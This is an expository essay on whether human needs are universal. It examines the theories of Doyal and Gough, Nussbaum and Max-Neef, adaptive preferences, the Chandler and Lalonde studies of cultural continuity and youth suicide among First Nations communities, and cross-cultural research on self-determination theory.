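The main attraction of this definition of "serious harm" is that it lets each person use her own idea of a good life instead of relying on one culture's. But it assumes that people have goals and that the worst thing about illness is that it interferes with them. Someone who thinks a good life consists in accepting her lot might find this a strange description of illness. Still, she probably wants to perform the duties of her station, and a serious illness could stop her. The assumption seems harmless if "goal" covers duties as well as ambitions.

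The second premise is weaker. A hermit appears to pursue her goal by avoiding social life. Gough says that people always achieve their goals through interaction with others, "past, present or future", and a hermit did learn to speak and pray from other people. But the fact that she once needed them doesn't show that she would come to serious harm if nobody visited her again.

The third premise is true of some minimum of health and autonomy, but how much a person needs depends on her goals. A bedridden writer may finish her book, while a farmer with the same illness loses his farm. Doyal and Gough nevertheless set the standard for everybody at the best level that any society has reached, or higher if that is feasible, and allow a lower one where resources are short. Gough suggests the Scandinavian countries as models. The four steps don't imply so high a standard. One could defend it by saying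 that people don't know what goals they will have later, so they need enough health and autonomy for many different lives. This is a reasonable argument, but not everybody places that much value on keeping their options open.

People who renounce health or choice are a harder case. A nun who vows obedience has to choose to take the vow, and then needs enough health and self-command to keep it. She might also leave the convent and need to run her own life. The argument therefore covers her fairly well, but it does not cover a man who means to fast to death for his faith. He needs some strength and a clear mind to carry out his plan, but beyond that point good health only delays his death. Doyal and Gough could say that starving harms him whatever he values, which may be true, but then they could no longer claim to derive his need from his own goals. They would do better to accept a few exceptions,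 since a need that nearly everyone has in every culture is universal enough for most purposes.

Another objection is that each culture has its own idea of health. Doyal and Gough reply with the example of tuberculosis. People explain the disease in very different ways, but it disables them whatever they call it. Those who have it also regard it as abnormal and try to overcome it, unless a famine or plague has made most of their neighbours ill too. This is convincing for tuberculosis, but less so for conditions that disable people mainly because of how others treat them. Someone who hears voices might be an outcast in one society and a respected healer in another.

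They make the same argument about severe depression, citing evidence that hopelessness, indecisiveness, a sense of futility and lack of energy occur together in all cultures and disable people in similar ways. This evidence is harder to assess than the evidence for tuberculosis, which has a known bacterial cause. If researchers identify depression by these symptoms, they will find the symptoms wherever they find depression. A stronger argument is that someone who feels hopeless and cannot make decisions will struggle to pursue any goal, whether her neighbours attribute her condition to an illness or a spirit.

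### Whether autonomy is a Western ideal

Gough strongly denies that the theory assumes a Western individual who depends on nobody. He says autonomy is relational: people develop it by interacting with and learning from others, and can exercise it only within institutions. He and his colleagues reached the same conclusion in a study of Bangladesh. But a person could learn from others how to make her own choices and then choose to live entirely for herself. The claim that autonomy depends on other people therefore doesn't settle how highly a culture should value it.

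A better defence is that basic autonomy is a very modest requirement, and people can need it without admiring independence. Jethima, who lives with her son in Kolkata, and Jayanti, who lives alone in Pune, both have it. Banerjee exercises it when he decides that cooperation matters more than independence. Gough points out that poor and oppressed people often have to be autonomous and inventive just to get by.

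The four steps support a universal need for basic autonomy, but critical autonomy requires a separate argument. Jayanti seems to exercise critical autonomy when she wears red in defiance of the custom for widows. Yet people can take a full part in their society without comparing its rules with those of others, and some societies discourage them from doing so. Gough says that questioning one's own way of life is especially necessary in the twenty-first century. That may be true, but it is a claim about present circumstances, and the derivation was supposed to hold for any form of life.

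The philosopher Kate Soper raises a more general problem in *A Theory of Human Need*, her essay on Doyal and Gough's book. She observes that the more abstractly a theory states universal needs, the less relativists will object and the less it will help anyone make policy. Few people deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when somebody tells them what that requires. Doyal and Gough try to connect abstract needs to specific requirements by listing features that satisfiers (the things that meet needs) must have in every culture, such as enough calories in food.

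Many relativists prefer a society with room for different ways of life to a dictatorship. In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal asks why, if not because people flourish less under a dictatorship. He thinks relativists cannot explain what "flourish" means without a universal theory of need. This is a fair challenge to those who condemn dictatorships everywhere. They could answer it with some other universal theory, but Soper's dilemma would apply to that theory as well.

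### Shared problems and rival answers

In *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that Aristotle identified each virtue by first finding a part of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices. All people face death, have bodily appetites and must divide up scarce resources. Courage then means responding well to the fear of death, moderation means responding well to appetite, and justice means responding well to scarcity. These definitions deliberately leave open what responding well involves. Societies disagree about that, but because they face the same problems, they are giving rival answers to the same questions.

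Nussbaum takes the word "thunder" as her model. People heard a noise in the clouds and named it before they knew what it was. Those who said that Zeus made the noise were wrong, but they were talking about the same thing as those who later explained it scientifically. Similarly, she treats Greek pride in one's own greatness and Christian humility as rival accounts of the proper attitude to one's own worth.

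Nussbaum considers three objections. The first is that a shared question may not have a single answer. People who experience scarcity are not experiencing justice itself, in the way that people who hear thunder are hearing the thing they want to explain. She concedes that several answers may survive criticism, but says that eliminating bad ones is still an achievement. Her example is a law in the Greek city of Cyme, under which a man accused of murder was guilty if his accuser could produce enough of the accuser's own relatives as witnesses. This reply is enough for criticising particular customs, but not for showing that there is one best way to live.

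The second objection, which Nussbaum thinks is the most serious, is that culture shapes the experiences themselves. The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the ancient Greeks did not treat sexual desire as a special moral problem, separate from hunger and thirst, or attach much moral importance to the sex of one's partner. Nussbaum accepts that nobody sees the world free of cultural influence, but she thinks people recognise a good deal of one another's experience, and that some facts about the body come before any interpretation of it. For example, Africans, Asians and Europeans use the protein in their food in the same way. This is good evidence that all people need protein, but weaker evidence that they all need affiliation or practical reason, which culture influences more.

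Karl Marx inspired the third objection, that some of these shared problems could disappear. Generosity, as Aristotle understood it, requires private property, which people could live without. Nussbaum leaves this question open, but doubts that any society could do without justice or courage.

Showing that people share problems does not establish that they share needs, so Nussbaum also asks which features of life are so important that we would not count a life as human without them. Her suggestions include practical reason, fellowship with others, and humour and play. Humour and play would be hard to defend using Doyal and Gough's argument, because people can pursue many goals without ever laughing. Nussbaum can include them because she relies openly on judgements about what makes a life human. This allows a richer list but makes it more important to know whose judgements they are.

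### Capabilities and the charge of paternalism

Nussbaum later turned these ideas into a list of capabilities, which are the things a person is really able to do or be. Amartya Sen had developed a similar approach in economics. In *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, Kao describes Nussbaum's central aim as ensuring that every individual can function in a "truly human way". The ten capabilities in Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks justice requires a society to bring everyone up to a threshold in each.

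The aim is to make people able to do these things, so they remain free not to do them. A man who fasts may eat as little as a man who is starving, but only the first could eat if he chose. So Nussbaum can respect someone who fasts for religious reasons and still hold that governments should prevent hunger. This answers one form of the charge of paternalism, that experts will force people to live by their list.

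That reply does not answer another form of the objection, which concerns what governments pay for. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who could have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment. They need exercise and only want the extension, but they would rather have the extension. It would be odd to insist on buying them the equipment, even if nobody made them use it. In 1989 the economist Nicholas Stern raised a similar question about policies that gave priority to basic needs. He asked in what sense needs are basic if people who can afford to meet them choose not to. People can need something they do not choose, as the diabetic does, but Griffin's example shows that such a need does not have to take priority over what they do choose, at least when leaving it unmet does little harm.

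Some defenders of universal needs reply that people should help decide what they need. Gough, for instance, wants experts to combine their knowledge with the experience of the people they hope to help, but he would allow no compromise on the general character of basic needs. People would therefore have a say in how to meet their needs, but not in whether health and autonomy count as basic needs. This position is consistent, because a vote cannot change what a diabetic needs. It also means that if the theory is wrong about basic needs, consulting people would not correct it.

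Critics also call such lists parochial. Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list, and has said that seeing people only in terms of their needs gives "a rather meagre view of humanity". Gough objects that nobody can compare very different cultures without a list. He adds that Sen's examples mix general conditions, such as good health, with specifically liberal values, such as being able to choose. Gough's own theory is open to the same objection, since it defines basic autonomy as the ability to make informed choices. *Lists and Thresholds* (Gough 2003) places that theory between Nussbaum's "thick" approach and Sen's "thin" one.

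Gough takes confidence from how much the various lists have in common. Sabina Alkire, who studies human development, found 39 of them and compared nine closely. But the people who wrote the lists often read one another's work, and Doyal and Gough borrowed from the philosopher David Braybrooke. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who had never seen the other lists, and strongest if some of them had expected to disagree.

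### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

The main objection to asking people what they want, instead of relying on disputed lists, is that people who have very little often stop wanting more. The social theorist Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously change them to suit the options they have. Sen argued that deprived people may accept their fate and want less, so satisfying their desires is poor evidence that they are doing well. Nussbaum made a similar point in 1987. She thought that starting from the body had the advantage of allowing criticism of a person's situation even when that person no longer wanted anything better.

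Adaptation is not always bad. Gough notes that it helps people to accept what they cannot change, and that rich people adapt too, by wanting more as they get more. Everyone's preferences depend on their circumstances, so we need a standard other than preference to decide which adaptations are harmful. Suppose one Bengali widow no longer wants to wear red and another no longer wants enough to eat. Both have adapted to custom, but only the second is clearly going without something she needs. Adaptive preferences are therefore a good reason to want some account of needs, but a poor reason to accept a particular one, because people who reject an item on a list of needs will also reject the claim that those who don't want it have adapted.

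People can also easily mistake a sensible compromise for an adapted preference. A widow may like red as much as ever but avoid it because her neighbours would shun her. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader stresses such cases and argues that people with adaptive preferences do not necessarily lack autonomy, since many are making the best of bad options. She is concerned only about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up if able to reflect on them in better conditions. Even then, Khader thinks outsiders should discuss the preference with the person before trying to change anything.

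Khader still needs a view of basic flourishing, so her account does not avoid the dispute about lists. But her last condition lets the person herself prove the outsiders wrong. If a widow who has always eaten last still does so after her family offers her an equal share, she may be acting from devotion, habit or fear, and somebody will have to ask her to find out which.

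## Needs and the ways of satisfying them

A widow who eats last needs enough food, but it does not have to be rice. Many defenders of universal needs apply similar reasoning to whole ways of life, treating Jethima's household in Kolkata and Jayanti's friends in Pune as two satisfiers of the same need for company. This would explain how needs could be universal when lives are so varied. But the explanation may be too easy, because one can describe almost any difference between two people as a difference in satisfiers.

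### Max-Neef's nine needs

The best-known theory of this kind came out of Latin American development work in the 1980s. In *Development and human needs*, the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef lists nine fundamental needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He counts food and shelter as satisfiers of subsistence, not as needs themselves. Max-Neef and colleagues worked on the theory for eighteen months with economists, psychiatrists, anthropologists and others, mostly from Latin America.

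People meet each need in four modes. "Being" covers personal qualities, "having" covers institutions, norms and tools, "doing" covers actions, and "interacting" covers places and settings. Nine needs and four modes make a matrix of 36 cells, which Max-Neef fills with examples of satisfiers. Four of the rows, shortened, look like this:

| Need | Being | Having | Doing | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
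| Affection | respect, generosity | friendships, family | share, express emotions | home, intimacy |
| Creation | imagination, boldness | skills, method | invent, compose | workshops, audiences |
| Identity | sense of belonging, differentiation | language, religions, customs | commit oneself, get to know oneself | everyday settings |
| Freedom | autonomy, rebelliousness | equal rights | dissent, choose, be different from | flexibility in time and space |

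Max-Neef's matrix puts family and friendships in the same cell, so it covers both mothers. It also includes creation, dissent and being different from other people, so Max-Neef can say that when Jayanti wears red, she meets a need for freedom that her neighbours share.

The theory postulates that human needs are few, finite and classifiable, and that they are the same in all cultures and periods. Max-Neef thinks that only the satisfiers change, and that a culture's choice of them is part of what defines it. One satisfier can meet several needs, as when a mother breast-feeds her baby and meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity at once. A single need may also require several satisfiers. He does not rank the needs, except to put staying alive first, but he thinks that a severe enough lack of any of them can crowd out everything else, and that a total lack of affection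 or a loss of identity may drive people to destroy themselves.

Max-Neef also sorts satisfiers into five types by how well they work:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violator or destroyer | Defeats the need it claims to meet, and others too | Censorship, in the name of protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of having met a need | Status symbols, for identity |
| Inhibiting satisfier | Meets one need in a way that makes others harder to meet | An over-protective family |
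| Singular satisfier | Meets one need and leaves the others alone | Insurance, for protection |
| Synergic satisfier | Meets one need and helps with others | Popular education, which also encourages participation |

Because of this typology, accepting the theory doesn't mean approving of whatever a culture does. If Jethima's son made every decision for her, his household would protect her but restrict her freedom, however traditional the arrangement was. But it takes judgement to put a practice in the right class, and Max-Neef's choices are open to dispute. For instance, he lists exile as a violator, but Julio Boltvinik (2024), in *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades*, objects that exile can protect people very well and is sometimes their only protection, though it does great harm to their other needs. Max-Neef also says that people in authority usually impose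 every type except the synergic one, but this is hard to believe of gifts, which he classes as singular satisfiers.

### How firm the list is

Max-Neef admits that, for lack of evidence, nobody can say with absolute certainty that fundamental needs are constant across history and cultures. He appeals instead to "common sense, along with some socio-cultural sensitivity". He thinks seven of the needs go back to *Homo habilis*, an early human species, but that the need for identity probably appeared later and the need for freedom much later still. He expects a need for transcendence to become universal one day. These views are hard to reconcile with his postulate that needs are the same in all historical periods. He could weaken the postulate to say that needs change only as slowly as the species does, and he comes close to this. But then he has to allow that new needs can develop, and the case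 for a need having always existed is weakest for freedom, which covers dissent and being different.

Boltvinik compared Max-Neef's needs with eight other schemes, including those of Maslow, Nussbaum, and Doyal and Gough. All eight included something like subsistence, but none included freedom, and only the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's included identity. Boltvinik says one could match freedom with the autonomy in some of the schemes by stretching its meaning a little, but he chose not to. Gough took confidence from how much different lists overlap, but Boltvinik's comparison suggests that the overlap depends a good deal on who does the matching.

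Boltvinik admires the matrix but thinks Max-Neef left it incomplete. He criticizes the way Max-Neef separates satisfiers from economic goods. For Max-Neef, studying is a satisfier, and books are goods that make studying more effective. Boltvinik replies that this works only when the satisfier is an activity. A house protects the people in it even if they do nothing, so the good meets the need directly. He also finds the four modes too rigid, since they classify friendships and even health systems as things that a person "has". Some satisfiers are also more general than the needs they are supposed to serve. Self-esteem, for example, appears as a means to affection, identity and freedom, although other theorists count it as a need itself.

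These faults matter less if the matrix is a tool for discussion. Gasper (2023) reads it this way in *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit*, and thinks its main contribution is to make people consider several kinds of satisfier and how each affects several needs. The working-paper version, *Manfred Max-Neef's model of human needs understood as a practical toolkit*, points out that Max-Neef took the idea of fundamental needs and the distinction between needs and satisfiers from earlier writers, and meant the model for development work, not academic philosophy or psychology. A village group fills in the cells to describe its present situation, then again to describe what it would take to meet its needs fully. Max-Neef reports that hundreds of Latin American communities responded enthusiastically. This is good evidence that the exercise is useful, but poor evidence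 that the nine needs are universal, because the groups were given the names of the needs and chose only what to write in the cells.

### What satisfiers have in common

Gough accepts the distinction between needs and satisfiers, but thinks that on its own it leads back to relativism. If a theory lists needs without specifying how to meet them, each culture can declare its own methods good enough. So he and Doyal look for the features that satisfiers must have in every culture, such as enough calories in food, and call them "universal satisfier characteristics". To find them, Gough would combine scientific knowledge of what causes health and autonomy with anthropologists' knowledge of how people live in different societies.

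The resulting list of eleven "intermediate needs" includes clean water, protective housing, safe child-bearing, security in childhood, appropriate education and "significant primary relationships". Gough argues that meeting one of these needs cannot make up for lacking another, since more education does not help someone who is starving. A flat may replace a cottage, and rice may replace bread, but housing cannot replace food. He also thinks each need has a threshold. More food improves a hungry person's health by less and less, until it makes no difference.

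This makes the theory specific about food, because a nutritionist can say how many calories a person needs and check whether a diet provides them. The theory is much less specific about company, since "significant primary relationships" leaves open how many relationships a person needs and whether they have to be with relatives. If company has a threshold as food does, Jethima may be well above it with three relatives at home, and her wistfulness about the full and noisy house of the past would express a want rather than a need. But it is hard to be sure, because nobody has a measure of company as good as the calorie.

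### Whether the thesis is empty

The main objection to the thesis that needs are universal and only satisfiers vary is that nothing could count against it. Jethima lives with her son, so one might say that she needs to live with him, or that she needs family, company, affection, or whatever keeps her from serious harm. The more broadly her need is described, the more people share it, from hardly anybody else to everybody. A universalist can therefore always reclassify an apparent difference in needs as a difference in satisfiers by describing the need more abstractly.

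Max-Neef's matrix describes the need for participation so broadly that opposite actions can satisfy it. It lists both "dissent" and "obey" under that need, so a man who defies his village council and a man who submits to it are both meeting it. That may be true, but if obedience and defiance both fit the theory, neither is much evidence for it. Relativists can do the reverse and describe needs so narrowly that no two people share one, which makes their thesis equally uninformative.

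An abstract description of a need can still be informative. Sailors used to get scurvy on long voyages and recovered when they ate lemons, while people in the Arctic avoided it without fruit by eating raw meat. Both groups needed vitamin C. This description is more abstract than saying that sailors needed lemons and Arctic hunters needed meat, but it explains why both diets worked and predicts that other foods with the vitamin will work and that foods without it will not. A claim about a shared need has content when it makes predictions like these, and three tests help to show whether it does.

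One test is whether we can identify the need apart from its satisfiers. Doctors could recognise scurvy without asking what a sailor had eaten. But if the only sign that people need to worship is that they worship, the need explains nothing. Travel is a need that is hard to separate from the means of meeting it. Boltvinik argues that new means of transport, from the cart to the aeroplane, produced the need to travel, and that scientists could hold world congresses only once they could fly to them.

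A second test is whether a substitute ends the harm. If two practices satisfy the same need, someone who loses one should recover when she gets enough of the other. A single failure does not prove that the needs are different, because the substitute may have been a bad one. But a universalist who blames the substitute every time, without independent reason to think it defective, again makes the thesis empty.

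The remaining test of a need is whether lacking it harms even people who don't value it. For example, sailors who had never heard of vitamins still got scurvy when they lacked vitamin C. If losing independence harms only people who value it, independence looks more like a personal value than a universal need. Psychologists have tried to apply this test across cultures, mostly to autonomy.

### The two mothers

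Jethima and Jayanti probably share a need for some company, which we can describe without mentioning sons or friends. A woman whom nobody talks to for months is likely to become lonely, and nobody will notice if she falls ill. This would be bad for Jayanti even though she is proud of living alone. Both women plausibly also need some control over their lives. Suppose Jethima's daughter-in-law decided when Jethima ate and slept and whether she could go out, and Jethima approved but became listless and depressed. She would be suffering from the lack of something she did not much value, as we should expect if she needs it.

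The substitution test is more informative, but nobody has carried it out on either of them. Suppose that Jethima's son took a job abroad with his wife and daughter, as Jayanti's sons did, and that she had no choice about staying behind. After a period of mourning for the old arrangement, she might get daily company from friends, or she might join a cousin's household. What happened next would help to show what she had needed:

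| What is true of Jethima | With friends every day | In a cousin's household |
|---|---|---|
| She needs company from anyone | Recovers | Recovers |
| She needs company, and only relatives can provide it | Does not recover | Recovers |
| She needs this son and this granddaughter | Does not recover | Does not recover |
| She prefers family but does not need it | Disappointed, but not seriously harmed | Mostly content |

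If Jayanti moved in with a son in Canada, she would face the opposite change, with plenty of company but less control. If she suffered even though the family was kind, this would suggest that company cannot make up for lost control, as Gough's view of needs implies. If she only complained, she may have valued living alone without needing it.

The value of these comparisons depends on how good the substitutes are. Friends who come for an hour a day don't provide as much company as a family that is there at every meal, so Jethima might fail to recover simply because she had less company. A woman of 73 also has less time to form close friendships than a woman of 40. A fair test would have to last for years and allow for both problems.

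The second row of the table also doesn't show whether Jethima has a different need from Jayanti's, namely a need for family, or the same need with fewer ways of meeting it, because both descriptions predict exactly the same results. To choose between them on the evidence, we would have to measure how much company Jethima gets from friends independently of whether it does her any good.

### Tastes and technologies

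Economists have a version of the same thesis. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes don't change capriciously or differ importantly between people. On their account, people want most goods only because they can combine them with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as health or the enjoyment of music. An experienced listener gets more enjoyment from each further hour of music than a beginner does, so she listens more, even though their tastes are the same. Stigler and Becker did not claim to have proved that tastes are the same, but they recommended assuming it because this leads economists to look for differences in prices, incomes and skills instead of explaining every puzzle by a difference in taste.

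This is a theory of what people want and not of what harms them, but its structure is the same as Max-Neef's, with wants in place of needs and methods of production in place of satisfiers. It also makes it easy to see what choices can and cannot reveal. Suppose Ann gets 3 units of companionship from an hour with her relatives and 1 unit from an hour at a club. If she spends *k* hours with relatives and *c* hours at the club, her total is

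3*k* + *c*.

Suppose instead that an hour with her relatives or at the club gives Ann 1 unit of companionship, but she cares three times as much about companionship with relatives. Her total is again 3*k* + *c*, so she would make the same choices as before. For example, she would still give up an hour with her relatives for four hours at the club but not for two. A yield of 1.5 units per hour with relatives and a weight of 2 would also produce the same behaviour. So however long we watch Ann choose, we cannot tell whether relatives are a better satisfier for her or whether she gives them more weight.

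We can also learn from Ann's choices whether her relatives and the club meet the same need. If she needs 6 units of companionship a week and has no use for more, two hours with her relatives are enough, and she should then lose interest in the club. If she still wants to go after ten hours with her relatives, the club must be giving her something they do not. It might be a different sort of companionship, or just a game of cards.

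We need evidence other than Ann's choices to separate yields from weights. A researcher could ask her how lonely she felt before and after each hour, or look for effects on her sleep. If an hour with relatives reduced her loneliness three times as much as an hour at the club, that would suggest a difference in satisfiers. It would not be conclusive, since their company may comfort her more because she cares more about them. The difference can matter in practice. A hearing aid may help if Ann gets little from the club because she is hard of hearing, but it won't change her preference if she gets as much companionship there as anywhere and simply cares more about her family.

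How Jethima and Jayanti live is also consistent with a difference in satisfiers, a difference in weights, or both. What they say suggests a difference in weights, at least for Jayanti, who talks about control over her life as mattering more than being looked after. Most likely, they both need company and control but weigh them differently, and they now meet these needs in different ways because each has spent decades getting used to one kind of life. The difference in how they meet their needs may be the hardest to change.

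### Satisfiers that nothing can replace

Rice can replace bread, but it is much less clear that one language, homeland or religion can replace another. A satisfier is irreplaceable when that particular thing is part of what the person needs. Needs could still be universal even if some satisfiers are irreplaceable. Everybody might need an identity, for example, and Max-Neef lists language, religions, customs and historical memory among the things that provide one. He also counts forced migration and the imposition of alien values as causes of "poverty of identity". But if people cannot exchange one of these satisfiers for another, the fact that everyone needs an identity does little to help someone who has lost her language.

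People sometimes call a thing irreplaceable when it is only hard to replace. An old man who moves to a country whose language he does not know may never learn it well enough to joke with his neighbours, while a child who moves with him will probably learn it within a few years. Whether the new language can replace the old one also depends on what she needs it for. It can do so completely for talking to the people around her, but it will not let her talk to a grandmother who speaks only the old language, or understand the songs her grandmother sings.

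A homeland is similar. A refugee can find safety, work and friends in a new country, but she cannot find her parents' graves there, or the river in her people's stories. The tests above apply to whether she needs these things or only misses them. Religion raises a further problem, because a believer is unlikely to accept a mosque in exchange for a church, or the reverse, even if a sociologist says that both provide community and comfort. She thinks her religion is true, and its truth is not a service that another institution could provide. She may well deny that her religion is a satisfier of some more basic need.

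### Cultural continuity and youth suicide

Striking evidence that losing a particular culture does serious harm comes from British Columbia. Canadian governments had long suppressed the languages and religions of the indigenous peoples there, known as First Nations, and taken control of their children's education. In their 1998 paper *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde asked why some First Nations communities had lost many young people to suicide and others none.

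Chandler and Lalonde's explanation starts from a need that they take to be universal. To care about her future, a person has to see herself as the same person through all the changes in her life. They had asked adolescents to explain what made them the same person over time. Nearly all of those who were not suicidal could give some answer, including psychiatric patients, but more than four in five of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents could not. Chandler and Lalonde proposed that a culture normally helps young people keep this sense of continuity, and that a community whose own continuity is broken cannot help them as much. The interviews fit this explanation, although despair might also cause a young person to lose her sense of a future.

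To test the idea on communities, they took the coroner's records of all suicides in the province from 1987 to 1992. Of 2,495 deaths, 220 were of First Nations people. Among people aged 15 to 24, the yearly rate was 108 per 100,000 for First Nations and 24 for the whole province. But the rate varied enormously between the 196 bands, which are the officially recognised communities, and between the larger groups to which they belonged:

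| Grouping | Number of groups | Lowest yearly youth rate per 100,000 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | 196 | 0 | 3,636 |
| Tribal councils | 29 | 0 | 633 |
| Language groups | 16 | 0 | 208 |

Chandler and Lalonde then scored each band on six markers of cultural continuity: whether it had pursued claims to its traditional lands, achieved some self-government, had facilities for cultural activities, and controlled its education, its health services, and its police and fire services. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, they report that bands with all six markers had no youth suicides in the period, while bands with none of them had a rate more than ten times the national average. When they repeated the study for 1993 to 2000, the suicides were again concentrated in a small share of the bands, mostly the same ones.

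Poverty does not seem to explain the pattern. Chandler and Lalonde combined six measures, including unemployment, crowding and education, into an index of each band's prosperity. Its correlation with suicide was only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. But nearly all the bands were poor, so the study could not compare poor communities with rich ones. Remoteness also explained little.

The main weakness is that the bands are small. A single death over five years in a band with five or six young people would produce the highest rate in the table, 3,636. If every band had 100 young people, all facing the same average risk, about half of the bands would still have no youth suicides in six years by chance alone. The actual figure was 111 of 196, so the number of bands without suicides is not in itself good evidence that some communities protect their young people better. Chandler and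 Lalonde reply that the differences persist when they group the bands by tribal council or language. The differences do persist, but the table shows that they become much smaller.

One of the summary figures also seems to be wrong. Chandler and Lalonde later reported that more than 90% of the youth suicides in the first period occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands. But if 111 bands had none, 85 had at least one. At most 19 of those 85 could belong to the 10%, so at least 66 deaths occurred in other bands. Those deaths would be less than a tenth of the total only if there had been more than 600 youth suicides, and the coroner recorded only 220 suicides among First Nations people of all ages. The association with the six markers does not depend on this figure, but the deaths were probably less concentrated in a few bands than it suggests.

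The suicide counts are also imprecise, because coroners record some suicides as accidents and it is often uncertain whether a person who died belonged to a First Nation. The markers describe bands, not individuals, so they do not show whether the young people who died had been less involved in their culture than their neighbours. It is also unclear what causes what. A community that has lost several young people may have little energy left for a land claim, and something else, such as good leadership or a less violent history, could lead to both more self-government and fewer deaths.

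Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde added a measure closer to culture in the everyday sense. *Aboriginal language knowledge and youth suicide* (2007) compared British Columbian bands by how many of their members could hold a conversation in their own language. The yearly youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in bands where at least half could, and about 97 in the others. Language also helped predict suicide after they accounted for the six earlier markers. But only a few bands had that many speakers, so one or two more deaths would have raised the lower rate considerably. A language is also most likely to survive where governments did the least damage to everything else, which may itself help explain the lower suicide rate.

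If these associations are causal, they count against the idea that any functioning culture will do. English is the usual language in most of the province, and young people in bands with few speakers of their own language could still use it at school, at work and with their friends, so they had a shared language. But this is not an entirely fair test of replacing one culture with another, because governments imposed English on people whom they were also depriving of land and power, and many English speakers did not treat them as equals. A replacement that people choose, and that comes with full acceptance, might do much less harm, but we cannot tell from these studies.

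Most of the six markers measure control more than tradition. A band-run fire service, for example, is not a traditional institution, and people in any culture might want a say over their schools and clinics. Doyal and Gough could therefore read the 1998 results as evidence for a universal need for autonomy, with self-government as one satisfier of it. Chandler and Lalonde's own theory also allows new satisfiers, because it requires only that a community have some workable way of connecting its past with its future. On that reading, a people can replace many of its institutions, provided that the new ones are its own and continue its own history, for which another people's history could not substitute.

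Language is the better test of whether a particular tradition is irreplaceable, because it was not one of the six markers. The relevant comparison is between bands that had most of the markers but few speakers and bands where most people spoke the language. If young people in the first group were at least as safe, then land, schools and self-government can meet the same need as the language. If they were less safe, and the difference persisted across enough years and bands, it would be much harder to regard the language as one satisfier among many.

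## Whether the same needs matter to well-being everywhere

If a need is universal, people should be harmed when it isn't met, even if they don't value it. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan make this kind of claim in self-determination theory. In 2000, they formally identified three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020). Competence is feeling able to do what one sets out to do, and relatedness is feeling close to other people. Other psychologists had already proposed needs much like competence and relatedness, and most of the argument about culture concerns autonomy.

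In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly rather than feeling pressured or controlled. It does not mean independence. Jethima, who is content in her son's household, and Jayanti, who is proud to live alone, both seem to be autonomous in this sense. A mother who stays with her son only because she fears gossip is not, and neither is a widow who lives alone because her children have turned her out. Doyal and Gough instead use the word for the ability to make informed choices. Someone whose family has never let her decide anything may still willingly do as they ask, and a questionnaire about her feelings would then record her need for autonomy as met.

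Some psychologists think that culture creates psychological needs, and that people benefit mainly, or only, from satisfying the needs that they or their culture value. If so, autonomy should improve well-being a lot for Americans and much less for people in East Asia, where harmonious relationships supposedly matter more. Self-determination theorists predict that autonomy will benefit both groups about equally.

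In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) accept that all people have the same needs, but allow that cultures may differ in how much they emphasise each need, in the opportunities they offer for meeting it, and in how people meet it. For example, one student may feel autonomous when following her parents' advice, and another only when making up her own mind. They also expect people to differ in how much they care about each need, but to benefit from meeting it to roughly the same degree.

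### Comparing answers from different countries

To compare countries, researchers need a questionnaire that measures the same thing in the same way in each one, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose people in three countries rate how free they feel in what they do, and that each step up in how willingly they act raises well-being by one point in all three countries.

| True willingness | Answer in A | Answer in B | Answer in C | Well-being in all three |
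|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

People in country A answer exactly as they feel. People in country B are more modest and answer one point lower than they feel. People in country C think the question is partly about living apart from their parents, so a one-point change in willingness changes their answers by only half a point.

A researcher who compared average answers would wrongly conclude that people in B are less autonomous than people in A. But she would correctly estimate how much autonomy matters in B, because well-being still rises by one point for each point on the scale. In C she would get this wrong as well, because well-being rises by two points for each point on the scale, so autonomy would seem to matter twice as much as it does in A.

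Statisticians describe each answer as *a* + *b* × (true level), plus some noise. If *b* is the same in every country, the questionnaire has metric invariance, and researchers can compare how strongly autonomy goes with well-being. If *a* is also the same, the questionnaire has scalar invariance, and researchers can compare averages too. In the example, *a* differs in B and *b* differs in C.

Noise can also create false differences. Reliability measures how free a set of questions is from noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Chen's studies, the reliability of the autonomy questions was 0.69 in Belgium but only 0.47 in China. If the true correlation with well-being were 0.5 in both countries, this noise would lower the measured correlation to about 0.42 in Belgium and 0.34 in China, even with a perfect measure of well-being. Chen and colleagues used a statistical method that corrects for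 this, but many simpler comparisons between countries do not.

### Chen's studies of adolescents and students

The study with the noisy autonomy questions compared 324 Chinese high-school pupils with 359 Belgian first-year psychology students. The students rated nine statements, such as "I feel my choices express my true self", on a scale from 1 to 5, and then rated how important each feeling was to them. The measure of well-being combined self-esteem with a lack of depressive symptoms.

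Chen and colleagues found that students who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy scored about 0.36 of a standard deviation higher on well-being, with the other needs held constant. The figure for competence was 0.41. Relatedness had no separate effect, although students who felt close to others did have higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms. The results did not differ significantly between the countries, or between students who valued a need more and those who valued it less.

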